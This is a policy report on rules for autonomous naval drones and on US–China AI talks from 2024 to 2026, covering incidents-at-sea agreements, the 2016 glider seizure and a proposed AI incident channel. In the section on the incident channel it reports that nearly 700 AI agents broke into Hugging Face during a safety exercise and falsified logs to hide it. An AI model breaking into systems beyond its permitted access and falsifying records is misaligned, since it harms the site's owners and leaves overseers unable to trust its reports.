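Autonomous boats strengthen the Russian case for an agreed distance. A captain can judge what "well clear" means in a particular sea, but a programmer has to turn it into a number. If American engineers chose 500 metres and Chinese engineers chose 1,000, the Chinese software would record a violation every time an American boat passed at 700 metres, even though both boats were following the same written rule.

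An opponent could also abuse a published distance, for example by crossing the line repeatedly to see how the boat reacts. CNAS calls the information gained this way "stimulative intelligence". A published distance is less dangerous if it only obliges others to keep away, because a careless helmsman can start a battle if crossing the line also triggers a shot.

### The rules between the United States and China

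Written agreements between the United States and China already contain much of the 1972 US–Soviet agreement. In 1998 the two countries' defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up annual consultations like those the United States had held with the Soviet Union. The Americans kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it sounded like the Cold War. The agreement also left out the signals that American and Soviet captains had used to tell each other what they were about to do.

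A group of Pacific navies filled that gap with the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a non-binding set of signals and safety procedures for warships and naval aircraft that meet by chance. Twenty-one navies reaffirmed their commitment to the signals at a meeting in Qingdao, China, in April 2014.

In November 2014 the two defence ministries signed a memorandum of understanding on encounters at sea and in the air. Under the memorandum, commanders use the code's signals and should avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns, fire-control radars or torpedo tubes at the other side. The ministries added an annex on encounters between aircraft in 2015.

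The ban on aiming radars could prevent the kind of drone-boat battle described earlier, which began when an American boat pointed its weapons radar at an unknown vessel. If both navies had programmed their boats to obey the ban, the Chinese boat would have had no radar signal to react to.

Crewed ships and aircraft have not always followed these rules. Chinese warships have made dangerously close approaches to American ships since 2014, and the U.S. Naval Institute's article on China gives several reasons why the rules work less well than the Soviet ones did. Both sides now publicise incidents, often with video, so an admiral who admitted to bad flying would embarrass the whole country. The Chinese agreements are between defence ministries, while the 1972 agreement bound the US and Soviet governments, and Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact. Some of the dangerous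 behaviour may also be deliberate, which safety rules do little to prevent. Admiral Samuel Paparo has said he believes Chinese crews have orders to be more aggressive, to make foreign forces leave.

Pedrozo, who advised the Pentagon during the 1998 negotiations, argued in 2012 against copying the Soviet agreement. One of his reasons was that it would flatter a Chinese navy that was no match for the American one and had no aircraft carrier in service. That reason is weaker now that China has more warships than any other country.

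His other main objections remain strong. Washington and Moscow wanted their navies to be free to sail anywhere, whereas Beijing objects to foreign military activity within 200 nautical miles of its coast. Between 2005 and 2009, Chinese government agencies outside the navy carried out most of the harassment of American ships. In March 2009, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels stopped in front of the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* and forced it to make an emergency stop. An agreement between navies would not bind such ships or the coast guard cutter in the imagined sinking, though a clause modelled on the 1973 protocol could at least forbid a naval drone from making a mock attack on the cutter.

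### What the texts leave out

Suppose a Chinese frigate meets an American drone boat at night in the South China Sea, and its captain wants to follow the rules.

The 2014 US–China memorandum on air and maritime encounters seems to exclude uncrewed ships. It defines a military vessel by referring to the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea and to Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. Article 29 requires a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. The code also excludes uncrewed vessels, Shugart writes, though it does mention uncrewed aircraft.

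If the captain decides to treat the boat as a warship anyway, the captain would next call it on the radio. The boat may lack equipment for the usual frequencies or software that can interpret the call. The captain cannot tell whether silence means a refusal, a broken radio or a boat that was never able to answer. The code provides no way to communicate with an uncrewed vessel, or for two uncrewed vessels to communicate with each other.

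The memorandum sets few limits on harassing an uncrewed boat. It tells commanders not to shine lights at another vessel's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but an uncrewed boat has neither, and no clause covers dazzling its cameras or jamming its control link. Jamming may be more dangerous than a searchlight, because a boat that loses its link may continue its mission. The US–Soviet agreement has the same gap, so it did not protect the American drone that a Russian fighter struck over the Black Sea in 2023.

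The annex on aircraft has similar problems. Shugart finds that its rules on avoiding collisions are ambiguous for uncrewed aircraft and give little guidance on how two of them should behave towards each other.

The international collision rules underlie all these texts and apply to every vessel on the high seas, including warships. They require a lookout at all times, but Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* points out that an empty boat cannot keep one in the ordinary sense. A camera and a microphone might serve as a lookout, but the rules were written for people. They would also need to define who is the master of an uncrewed ship, what a remote operator is responsible for, and which lights and distress signals such a ship should use.

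The US Department of the Navy's *Certifications and Exemptions Under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (2008) classed four drone boats as vessels of the Navy. It exempted them from some of the collision rules because their construction and purpose made full compliance impossible.

### The drone that China seized in 2016

On 15 December 2016, the American survey ship *Bowditch* was about to recover two underwater gliders, small drones that collect ocean data, in the South China Sea northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese naval ship that had been following the *Bowditch* launched a small boat, whose crew took one of the gliders.

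The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel" of the United States. Such a vessel remains under its own country's authority, and no foreign navy may board or seize it on the high seas. China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and picked it up to protect passing ships. China returned the glider without accepting the Pentagon's description.

The two governments disagreed about whether the glider was a vessel. If it was, China had seized a US Navy vessel. Chinese sailors could claim to have removed a hazard if it was only a device, but that did not entitle them to keep it. The 2014 memorandum already provided that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without consent, but this clause was of little use without agreement on whether the glider was a vessel.

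Lawyers have not settled whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship, according to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*. One side relies on Article 29, which requires a crew. The other side, which CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* supports, points out that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, already treats autonomous cargo vessels as ships. The main treaty on pollution from ships also covers vessels "of any type whatsoever". This is a good argument for calling a drone boat a ship but a weaker one for calling it a warship, since Article 29 sets further requirements. The law of the sea also gives immunity on the high seas to government ships on non-commercial service, and because that rule doesn't mention a crew, it could protect drone boats even if they don't count as warships.

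Nobody was hurt in the 2016 incident, and the glider was cheap and unarmed. A Chinese patrol would find it harder to ignore an armed boat drifting towards it. In *Caught in the Undertow*, Baker (2025) suggests that the poor fit between maritime law and uncrewed vessels may contribute to unpredictable escalation, especially when states use these vessels to apply pressure short of war.

Giving every drone warship status would protect it from seizure, but would also make its loss more serious. Leaders have often dismissed the loss of a drone because it was only a machine. If Washington had spent years insisting that its drone boats were warships, a president would find it harder to ignore the sinking of one. A narrower rule could forbid seizure and require the prompt return of lost craft, regardless of their legal status. It would have covered the glider without raising the question of what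 an attack on a drone means.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In a 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement". The agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near foreign forces, and let militaries share information about where they deploy them. The two militaries would also consult after an incident, possibly over a hotline.

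A foreign navy cannot inspect the software of an autonomous boat, which is one of the hardest problems in controlling such weapons. The proposal avoids this problem by setting rules for behaviour the navy can see, such as whether the boat keeps its distance or points a gun. Horowitz and Scharre compare this with prize law, the old European rules about which ships a warship or licensed privateer could capture and how it had to treat their crews. Other states judged a captain by what he did because he was months from home and beyond his government's control, as an autonomous boat may be.

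They argue that the best rules are ones a country would hurt itself by breaking. For example, an army has a selfish reason to accept surrender, because killing prisoners teaches its enemies to fight to the death. Their main candidate for autonomous weapons is a "shoot-second" posture, in which a weapon never fires unless someone fires at it. A country could announce this policy on its own, and if its rivals did the same, no autonomous weapon would fire the first shot.

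A rule that uncrewed boats may fire only when attacked depends on the boats detecting attacks correctly. Suppose each boat mistakes something harmless for an attack once in 10,000 hours at sea. If each navy keeps 100 boats on patrol, the two fleets spend 4,800 boat-hours at sea every day, and a boat will fire without having been attacked about once every two days. The navies could greatly reduce these errors by letting a boat fire only after something has hit it, since a boat is much less likely to detect a hit by mistake than a launch. But a boat that waits for a hit may not survive to fire back. A navy could accept that risk for cheap boats in peacetime, but would be much less likely to accept it for a large ship during a crisis.

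Submarine warfare is a discouraging precedent for such rules. Prize law required a warship to stop a merchant vessel and see to the safety of its crew before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was exposed to gunfire, and Germany abandoned the rule during the First World War. Horowitz and Scharre cite this case to warn that rules fail when a new weapon is most effective if its users break them.

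Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous craft with paint, lights or radio broadcasts, so that a foreign captain knows what kind of craft is approaching. But a navy could mark its boats falsely. If it expected rivals to be gentler with remotely piloted boats, it would have a reason to mark all its boats that way. Many boats also switch between modes, so a marking could become wrong within hours. Horowitz and Scharre accept that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be as dangerous as no signal.

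Some Chinese officers have shown interest in the general idea. In 2020 Zhou Bo, then a serving senior colonel, called for US–China confidence-building measures that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as a model.

### Shugart's three options

Shugart turned this idea into specific changes to the existing texts. His proposals cover all uncrewed craft, including remotely piloted ones, because nobody can reliably tell from the outside whether a craft is autonomous or remotely piloted. Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the project, adds that many remotely piloted craft may become autonomous when they lose their link.

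The first option is for the United States to declare unilaterally that its uncrewed craft will follow the 2014 and 2015 rules and the code for encounters at sea. Allies and partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines would preferably join the declaration. The United States would keep the right to suspend the policy. Shugart told Breaking Defense that Washington would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway. Predictable American boats would also make accidents less likely, even if Chinese boats behaved badly. The main drawback is that Beijing might distrust a rule that Washington wrote by itself.

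The second is a minimal amendment, in which the two governments would add a few words to the existing agreements to cover uncrewed vessels and aircraft. Both would promise to follow current international rules as far as practicable until better ones exist. This would settle the captain's first question in the encounter above and extend the ban on aiming radars to drone boats, but it would not by itself equip the boat to answer by radio.

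The third option is a fuller agreement that would fill more of the gaps. It would provide working frequencies for talking to uncrewed craft, and both sides would agree not to blind the craft's navigation sensors or interfere with their control links. It would also ban nuclear weapons from uncrewed ships, aircraft and submarines. That ban may be awkward for Washington, since the Pentagon's policy is not to discuss whether a particular ship or aircraft carries nuclear weapons.

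Either side could exempt its uncrewed craft from all of the fuller agreement except the nuclear ban, at any time and for as long as it liked. This escape clause makes the agreement easier to sign but also to abandon. It could still be useful if a government had to announce the exemption, because its rival would then know that the craft no longer followed the rules. Shugart's summary does not say whether notice would be compulsory.

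#### Zones without armed drones

Horowitz and Scharre suggested keeping autonomous craft out of certain areas, but recognized that countries would struggle to agree on which ones. The most dangerous waters are those that several countries claim, and a government that keeps its forces out of them may seem to be giving up its claim.

Shugart's version tries to avoid this problem by having the two sides agree in advance on types of area where uncrewed craft go unarmed, without naming any places. When tension rose, one or both militaries could announce that the rule applied to a particular stretch of water. The boats could stay, so neither side would have to give up its right to patrol there, but they would carry no missiles that a software fault could launch.

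An uncrewed boat without missiles can still ram a ship, and removing the missiles during a crisis would take time. The navy would have to recall or replace any boats already at sea. A navy that expected to fight might also see disarming its boats as the worst possible preparation. The rule would therefore work better if boats in the busiest waters normally sailed unarmed and navies rearmed them only after announcing it. But Shugart doubts that either side would accept permanent restrictions on a specific area.

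#### A signal that a craft is out of control

Shugart also wants a procedure for telling the other side that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue", meaning that its owner no longer effectively controls it. A similar signal already exists for ships that cannot manoeuvre as the collision rules require. They show two red lights, one above the other, at night and two black balls by day, so that other ships know to keep out of their way. But the signal does not distinguish a boat drifting with a dead engine from an armed one moving at 40 knots and choosing targets.

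A fuller signal could come from the craft, its owner or both. The craft could carry a small transmitter, separate from its main computer, that starts broadcasting when the control link has been dead for a set time or the craft has failed to obey an order. The transmitter must be separate because faulty software may be the last part of the craft to detect a problem, as in the imagined sinking. The owner could use a crisis channel to report the craft's last position, its speed and the weapons on board.

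Such a broadcast would alert every nearby ship to a valuable machine it could seize. No navy would use it in wartime. Even in peacetime, an admiral might wait an hour in the hope that the link came back, and the danger could arise during that hour. A rule that the other side must return captured craft, as China did in 2016, would make admirals less reluctant to send the broadcast.

A government could also falsely signal that it had lost control of a craft to excuse a deliberate attack. The agreement could discourage this by letting the other side disable any craft declared out of control, without that counting as an attack. A government that falsely declared ten boats out of control would then risk losing all ten. It might accept that loss to hit a sufficiently important target, so the signal would be better evidence of a real loss of control after one stray shot than after a strike on a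 major base.

### The exercise set in 2030

In 2023, CNAS tested a draft of Shugart's proposals with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Jacquelyn Schneider of Hoover ran a tabletop exercise, in which experts talk through an imaginary crisis. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States had sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines in the area.

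The organisers divided the participants into groups and told each group that a different set of rules had been in place before the crisis. Each group then worked out how events might unfold. The participants included current and former American officials, military officers, diplomats, academics and people from leading AI companies. One participant said that more hours of work had gone into confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all previous years.

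The exercise suggested that such rules may do little once a full crisis begins. Leaders may want to use uncrewed craft to pressure a rival without killing anyone, and the rules would limit their options for doing so. A ban on jamming, for example, would rule out one of the mildest ways to respond to a drone. Shugart concludes that the rules are worth having mainly because they could prevent a crisis.

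That benefit could still be large. If 1 incident in 500 grew into a serious crisis, 100 incidents a year would lead to a crisis about every five years. Forty incidents a year, the figure reported for the Soviet agreement after two years, would lead to one every twelve or thirteen years, even if both sides abandoned the rules in every crisis.

The exercise is modest evidence. It used one scenario, and Founders Pledge's list of participants mentions no Chinese officials or officers, so the groups had to guess how Beijing would treat the rules. Real crises suggest that governments may drop some rules and keep others. India and China had agreements limiting weapons along their disputed border when their troops clashed in 2020. Soldiers died, but they fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, and CNAS thinks the agreements may have kept the death toll down. Both sides have regularly violated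 the agreements since then.

By the same logic, a commitment to report a loss of control might outlast a ban on jamming. A navy under pressure has a reason to jam its rival's boats, but it gains nothing from letting the rival mistake an accident for an attack.

Breaking a rule can also make a crisis worse. If an American boat dazzled a Chinese drone's cameras today, China could complain about unfriendly behaviour. If an agreement prohibited dazzling, China could accuse the United States of breaking its word and use that to justify a stronger response.

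### Progress by the end of 2026

The collision rules are changing slowly. In early 2024 the IMO planned to issue voluntary guidance for autonomous ships in 2025 and mandatory rules in 2028, according to CNAS. At the end of 2024 it moved those dates to 2026 and 2032. The new code is for cargo ships, so it will not bind navies directly. It could still help them, because it will give engineers and courts an accepted meaning for "lookout" and "master" on a ship with nobody aboard.

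A change to the US–China texts could come much sooner, because only two governments have to agree. Their militaries held talks on maritime safety in Shanghai in November 2026, and Shugart designed a minimal amendment for such meetings. Neither government has announced an extension of the 2014 and 2015 rules to uncrewed vessels.

That amendment needs only a few words, but Chinese officials could object to having a traffic code for drones at all. Rules for how American drone boats should behave near China imply that the boats are allowed to be there, and Chinese officials distrust hotlines for the same reason. Their view may change as more Chinese uncrewed boats and aircraft operate far from home. Foreign navies could jam, board or carry off those machines, so Beijing will have more reason to want a rule against it.

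## What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI since 2024

Navies can write traffic rules for drone boats, but only political leaders can promise that people will keep making certain decisions in war. Between May 2024 and early December 2026, American and Chinese leaders published one such promise, which covers only nuclear weapons. They also started a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. After a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, an American official described a broader understanding on military AI, but neither government has published it.

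### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised official talks on the dangers of AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

The talks were held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to the American export controls that keep the most advanced chips from Chinese buyers. Afterwards, the Americans said publicly that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to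 American restrictions. Neither government announced an agreement.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The suspicion is understandable, because a country that is behind has more to lose from a limit and Washington was openly trying to keep China behind.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly.

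The published commitment covers only the decision to launch nuclear weapons, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes warning satellites, radars and communications. A government could let AI interpret all its warning data and still keep the commitment, as long as a person gave the order to launch. The commitment would not have prevented the Soviet false alarm of 1983, since humans already controlled the launch decision. It also does not define human control or provide any means of verification.

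The nuclear commitment would not cover an American drone boat that sank a Chinese cutter with a conventional missile. The call for prudence would apply, but it sets no specific rule for engineers or commanders to follow. The nuclear commitment was also easy to make, because neither government was known to want a machine to decide on nuclear war. Sullivan nevertheless calls it "a breaking of the seal" because it proved that the two countries could agree on something about AI. It also gave them a shared phrase, "human control", which both were still using two years later.

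### How a hacking model revived the talks

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but found it uninterested. The administration became interested in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from general release. Days before President Trump's trip to Beijing in May, officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. A senior American official said the White House wanted one but had not decided how formal it should be. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

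The two governments were still agreeing to create the channel in September, so it was not created in Beijing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), published on 17 May, opens with a plan to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to visit Washington in the autumn.

The idea returned in response to a hacking model, so officials were mostly thinking about software that could get into banks, hospitals and government databases. A private company might own that software, and the two governments had no line designed for reporting its failures. Autonomous weapons belong to armed forces, which already had a telephone link, though it was unreliable. This may explain why the later agreements fit a runaway hacking program better than a runaway autonomous boat.

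### What the Americans proposed in September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer discussed AI and tariffs with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The resulting plan consisted of a formal dialogue and a proposed mechanism for notifying the other side of a serious AI security incident, according to *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026), an Indonesian account of a *South China Morning Post* report. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that the officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

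Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The American proposal reportedly also covered an act by an autonomous system that the other country could mistake for an attack. Such a rule would fit the drone boat almost exactly, even if its drafters had cyberattacks in mind.

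China's commerce ministry called the New York session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The Geneva talks had been between diplomats, so different officials were handling AI by the time the presidents took it up.

### What the presidents agreed in Washington

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Just afterwards, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That night the White House published a fact sheet with three sentences on AI, which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese government's version. The two versions are so similar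 that officials probably negotiated the wording together.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
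| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The notification mechanism in the earlier proposal would have required each side to act when an incident happened. The most important difference is that the presidents agreed only to a "communication channel", which lets a government send a warning but doesn't oblige it to. The agreed wording also leaves out prompt warnings, the word "serious" and any mention of an act that could look like an attack. Washington could therefore say nothing about the drone boat without breaking the agreement.

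The texts also use different names for the technology. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to adopt the term "super intelligence." Trump told reporters he prefers it because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, and Chinese officials still use that term.

Trump's officials use "superintelligence" for AI in general, so for now the difference in wording is mostly one of style. It could still complicate a dispute over what the channel covers, because researchers normally reserve the word for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. An official who wanted to avoid reporting a mistake by a drone boat's much simpler software could argue that nothing superintelligent was involved, which would be harder to do if the wording were "AI incident".

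The leaders had different hopes for the talks. At the White House, Xi called for keeping the development of AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He also suggested that the two countries draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reported. Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Afterwards he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it led by at least a year, and that he did not want to open its AI up to China.

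A channel for reporting accidents can survive that disagreement, because a country can report a failure without slowing down or sharing its best models. But a useful report must include some details about the system that failed, and Trump's remarks suggest that American officials will be reluctant to reveal much. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He still expects the dialogue to help both governments understand the risks, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

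Four days after the agreement, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue. In the same answer, which Xinhua reported in Japanese, he argued that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Beijing evidently does not want two-country talks to replace a UN process in which China has many more potential allies.

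### What is public about the AI incident channel

Neither government has named an office to run the channel, and EconoTimes found nothing in their public statements about who would staff it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that it would probably need dedicated technical staff. They could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Public statements also don't specify whether the channel will be a telephone line, a text link or a list of email addresses.

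Washington and Beijing have not published a definition of an incident. Bessent spoke on 10 November of "serious incidents", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but did not explain how bad an incident has to be to count as serious.

Triolo thinks the most likely trigger is an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. This has already happened. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide the break-in, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI accidentally launching a cyberattack that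 shuts down a hospital.

Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson divides the possible incidents into unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. A drone boat that fires by mistake fits neither category well, because it would be in service, not in a laboratory, and nobody would have ordered the attack. It would still cause the kind of harm Chan describes, and Sisson's own four-phase model of a military crisis includes malfunctions.

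Triolo points out that Washington and Beijing would first need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents to them. Without such rules, the governments might not know about incidents they should report to each other. Weapons accidents would be easier to report in this respect, because the government owns the weapons and its officers should learn of an accident directly. But these reports would also involve military secrets, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

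Neither government has publicly set a deadline for sending a notice, though Bessent wants warnings to be "prompt". A notice within a day might be soon enough to stop the damage from a hacking agent from spreading. But after the drone boat fires, Chinese commanders might decide within an hour how to respond.

The governments also have not said publicly what should happen after an alert. They have announced no duty for the recipient to confirm that it got the message, answer questions or delay a response. Sisson thinks both countries' leaders should quickly be told about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, but the governments have not announced a procedure for that.

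Neither text includes or excludes weapons. The word "incident" is broad enough to cover an autonomous weapon if both governments read it that way. There is no public sign that they do, and Bessent's reference to each side's models suggests that the channel is meant for AI companies' products. Because the wording is vague, officials could use the channel for a weapons accident without amending anything. But a duty officer in Beijing would have no reason to expect a message about a missile on a line built for computer failures, and might not know whom to alert.

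### The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Bessent, who attended, then told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. He said both had agreed that a person should take part in every military decision an AI system makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

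If both governments meant this, it would go well beyond Lima, because it covers conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account of the meeting quotes Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). This is compatible with what Bessent said, but it does not mention weapons or military decisions. The evidence for a shared rule on military AI is therefore one American minister's description in a television interview, whereas both governments published the Lima commitment.

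Bessent's two statements are also hard to reconcile, because the first would require a person in every military decision made with AI, while the second implies that AI may act alone if the action is not major. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

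When a Patriot battery is in automatic mode, the crew watches and can stop a launch, so an American official could argue that humans are involved. A stricter reader would object that no person decides to fire. For the drone boat, the difficulty is what counts as "major". A single missile from a patrol boat is a small action by the standards of a war plan, but the government whose sailors it kills may consider it major. Nothing Bessent said suggests that the understanding would stop the Pentagon from buying weapons that choose their own targets.

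A promise of human involvement could also make an accident harder to explain. If Washington had assured Beijing that a person took part in every decision to fire, China would first ask who that person was after the sinking. The United States would then have to admit that it had broken its promise or name someone, which would make the attack look deliberate. A more useful promise would describe the weapons that may fire without human approval, so that a rival knew which ones could fail this way.

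Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, agrees with the presidents that humans need to keep making some decisions. Liao told VOA that unless those decisions are clearly defined, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Liao adds that too few concrete scenarios exist of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and wants governments to develop more before an accident forces them to.

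Other statements from the same week do not clarify the American position. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. Yet he told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Trump may not consider an agreement between two countries globalist, which would reconcile the remarks, but he did not explain.

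That same day, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint "Declaration toward Peace". It covers reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the reach of international courts and the danger of nuclear war, but not AI. On nuclear war, it renews a vow that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1985. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) examines the text line by line.

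### Economic officials in one room, officers in another

Bessent and He Lifeng chaired the first AI dialogue, UDN reports, and both were at the Shenzhen meeting. The newspaper lists mostly economic, foreign-policy and party officials as accompanying the presidents, and no defence officials from either side. On the same day, officers from both armed forces were in Shanghai for three days of talks on unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times. The two militaries are also responsible for the memorandum on crisis communication.

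This arrangement was at least partly the leaders' choice. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that diplomats would coordinate, the militaries would maintain regular dialogue, and trade and finance departments would strengthen their contacts. His remarks appear in *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese state-media supplement in the Los Angeles Times. Trade and finance officials came to handle AI because they were already meeting often and because much of the dispute over AI is about chips.

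Discussing AI through the economic channel has advantages. Vice Premier He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, the group of about two dozen people at the top of the Communist Party, and the Chinese defence minister does not. A message to He's office may therefore reach Xi sooner than one to the defence ministry. Economic contacts have also continued while Beijing was refusing to talk to the Pentagon. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen met Vice Premier Liu He in Zurich in January 2023, five months after China broke off military dialogues over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

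The main disadvantage is that Treasury officials lack military knowledge. They would not know which other boats ran the faulty software, where they were or whether they had obeyed an order to stop, and would have to call the Pentagon to answer any Chinese question about this. Going through the Treasury might not add much delay, since using the military line also requires political approval, but details can be lost at each extra office a message passes through. Washington might also send one account through the Pentagon and a slightly different one through the Treasury, which would make both harder to believe.

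Trade disputes could close the economic channel, as disputes over Taiwan have closed the military ones. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Bessent's department helped to draft the latest restrictions. Bessent is therefore supposed to build trust with China over AI accidents while also helping to restrict its access to AI chips. Chinese diplomats had to change the subject to discuss chips in Geneva, but chips are already part of the main business of the officials who have succeeded them in the AI dialogue.

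Autonomous weapons are both a military and an AI matter, so officials in the AI dialogue and the naval talks could each reasonably leave the subject to the other group. Bessent expected the next round of the AI dialogue to cover testing of advanced models, and the naval talks deal with how ships and aircraft behave. Neither group has publicly discussed what the two countries would tell each other if a weapon's software failed. Trump and Xi could assign the subject to either group, since each is both head of state and commander of his country's armed forces.

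### The November dialogue and the Miami summit

Bessent said on 10 November that the next talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The agenda would include ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping the technology subject to human judgement. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed the talks for 27 November. As of 5 December, there was no public report that they had taken place.

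The promised exchange may have taken place in private or been delayed by a few weeks. Washington may also count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange. The Korea Times suggested in September that this was what the White House meant. Neither government has announced that the incident channel is working.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, Sky News Arabia reports. The two countries' trade truce runs out on 10 January, so tariffs and rare-earth metals will leave the leaders less time for AI. In two sentences, a joint statement could name the offices that will answer the channel and confirm that it covers weapons.

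## What stands in the way of an agreement on autonomous weapons

An agreement on autonomous weapons would have to specify which weapons it covers and give each government some reason to believe that the other is complying. Washington and Beijing define these weapons so differently that they could sign the same ban and disagree about what it prohibits. Checking compliance would be even harder, because a foreign navy watching a drone boat cannot see whether a person or a program decided what it did.

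### American policy

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons controls how the armed forces develop and field autonomous weapons, but does not ban any type. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The weapon must complete its attack within the area and time its commander intended, or else stop or request an operator's input. If engineers substantially change its algorithms or intended targets, it needs new approvals.

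Some weapons are exempt from this senior review. One exemption covers supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed ships from missiles and other objects when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle. Another covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed boats and vehicles. An American drone boat would therefore not need the review to carry an automatic gun that shoots down drones, but one that hunts missile boats would. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons.

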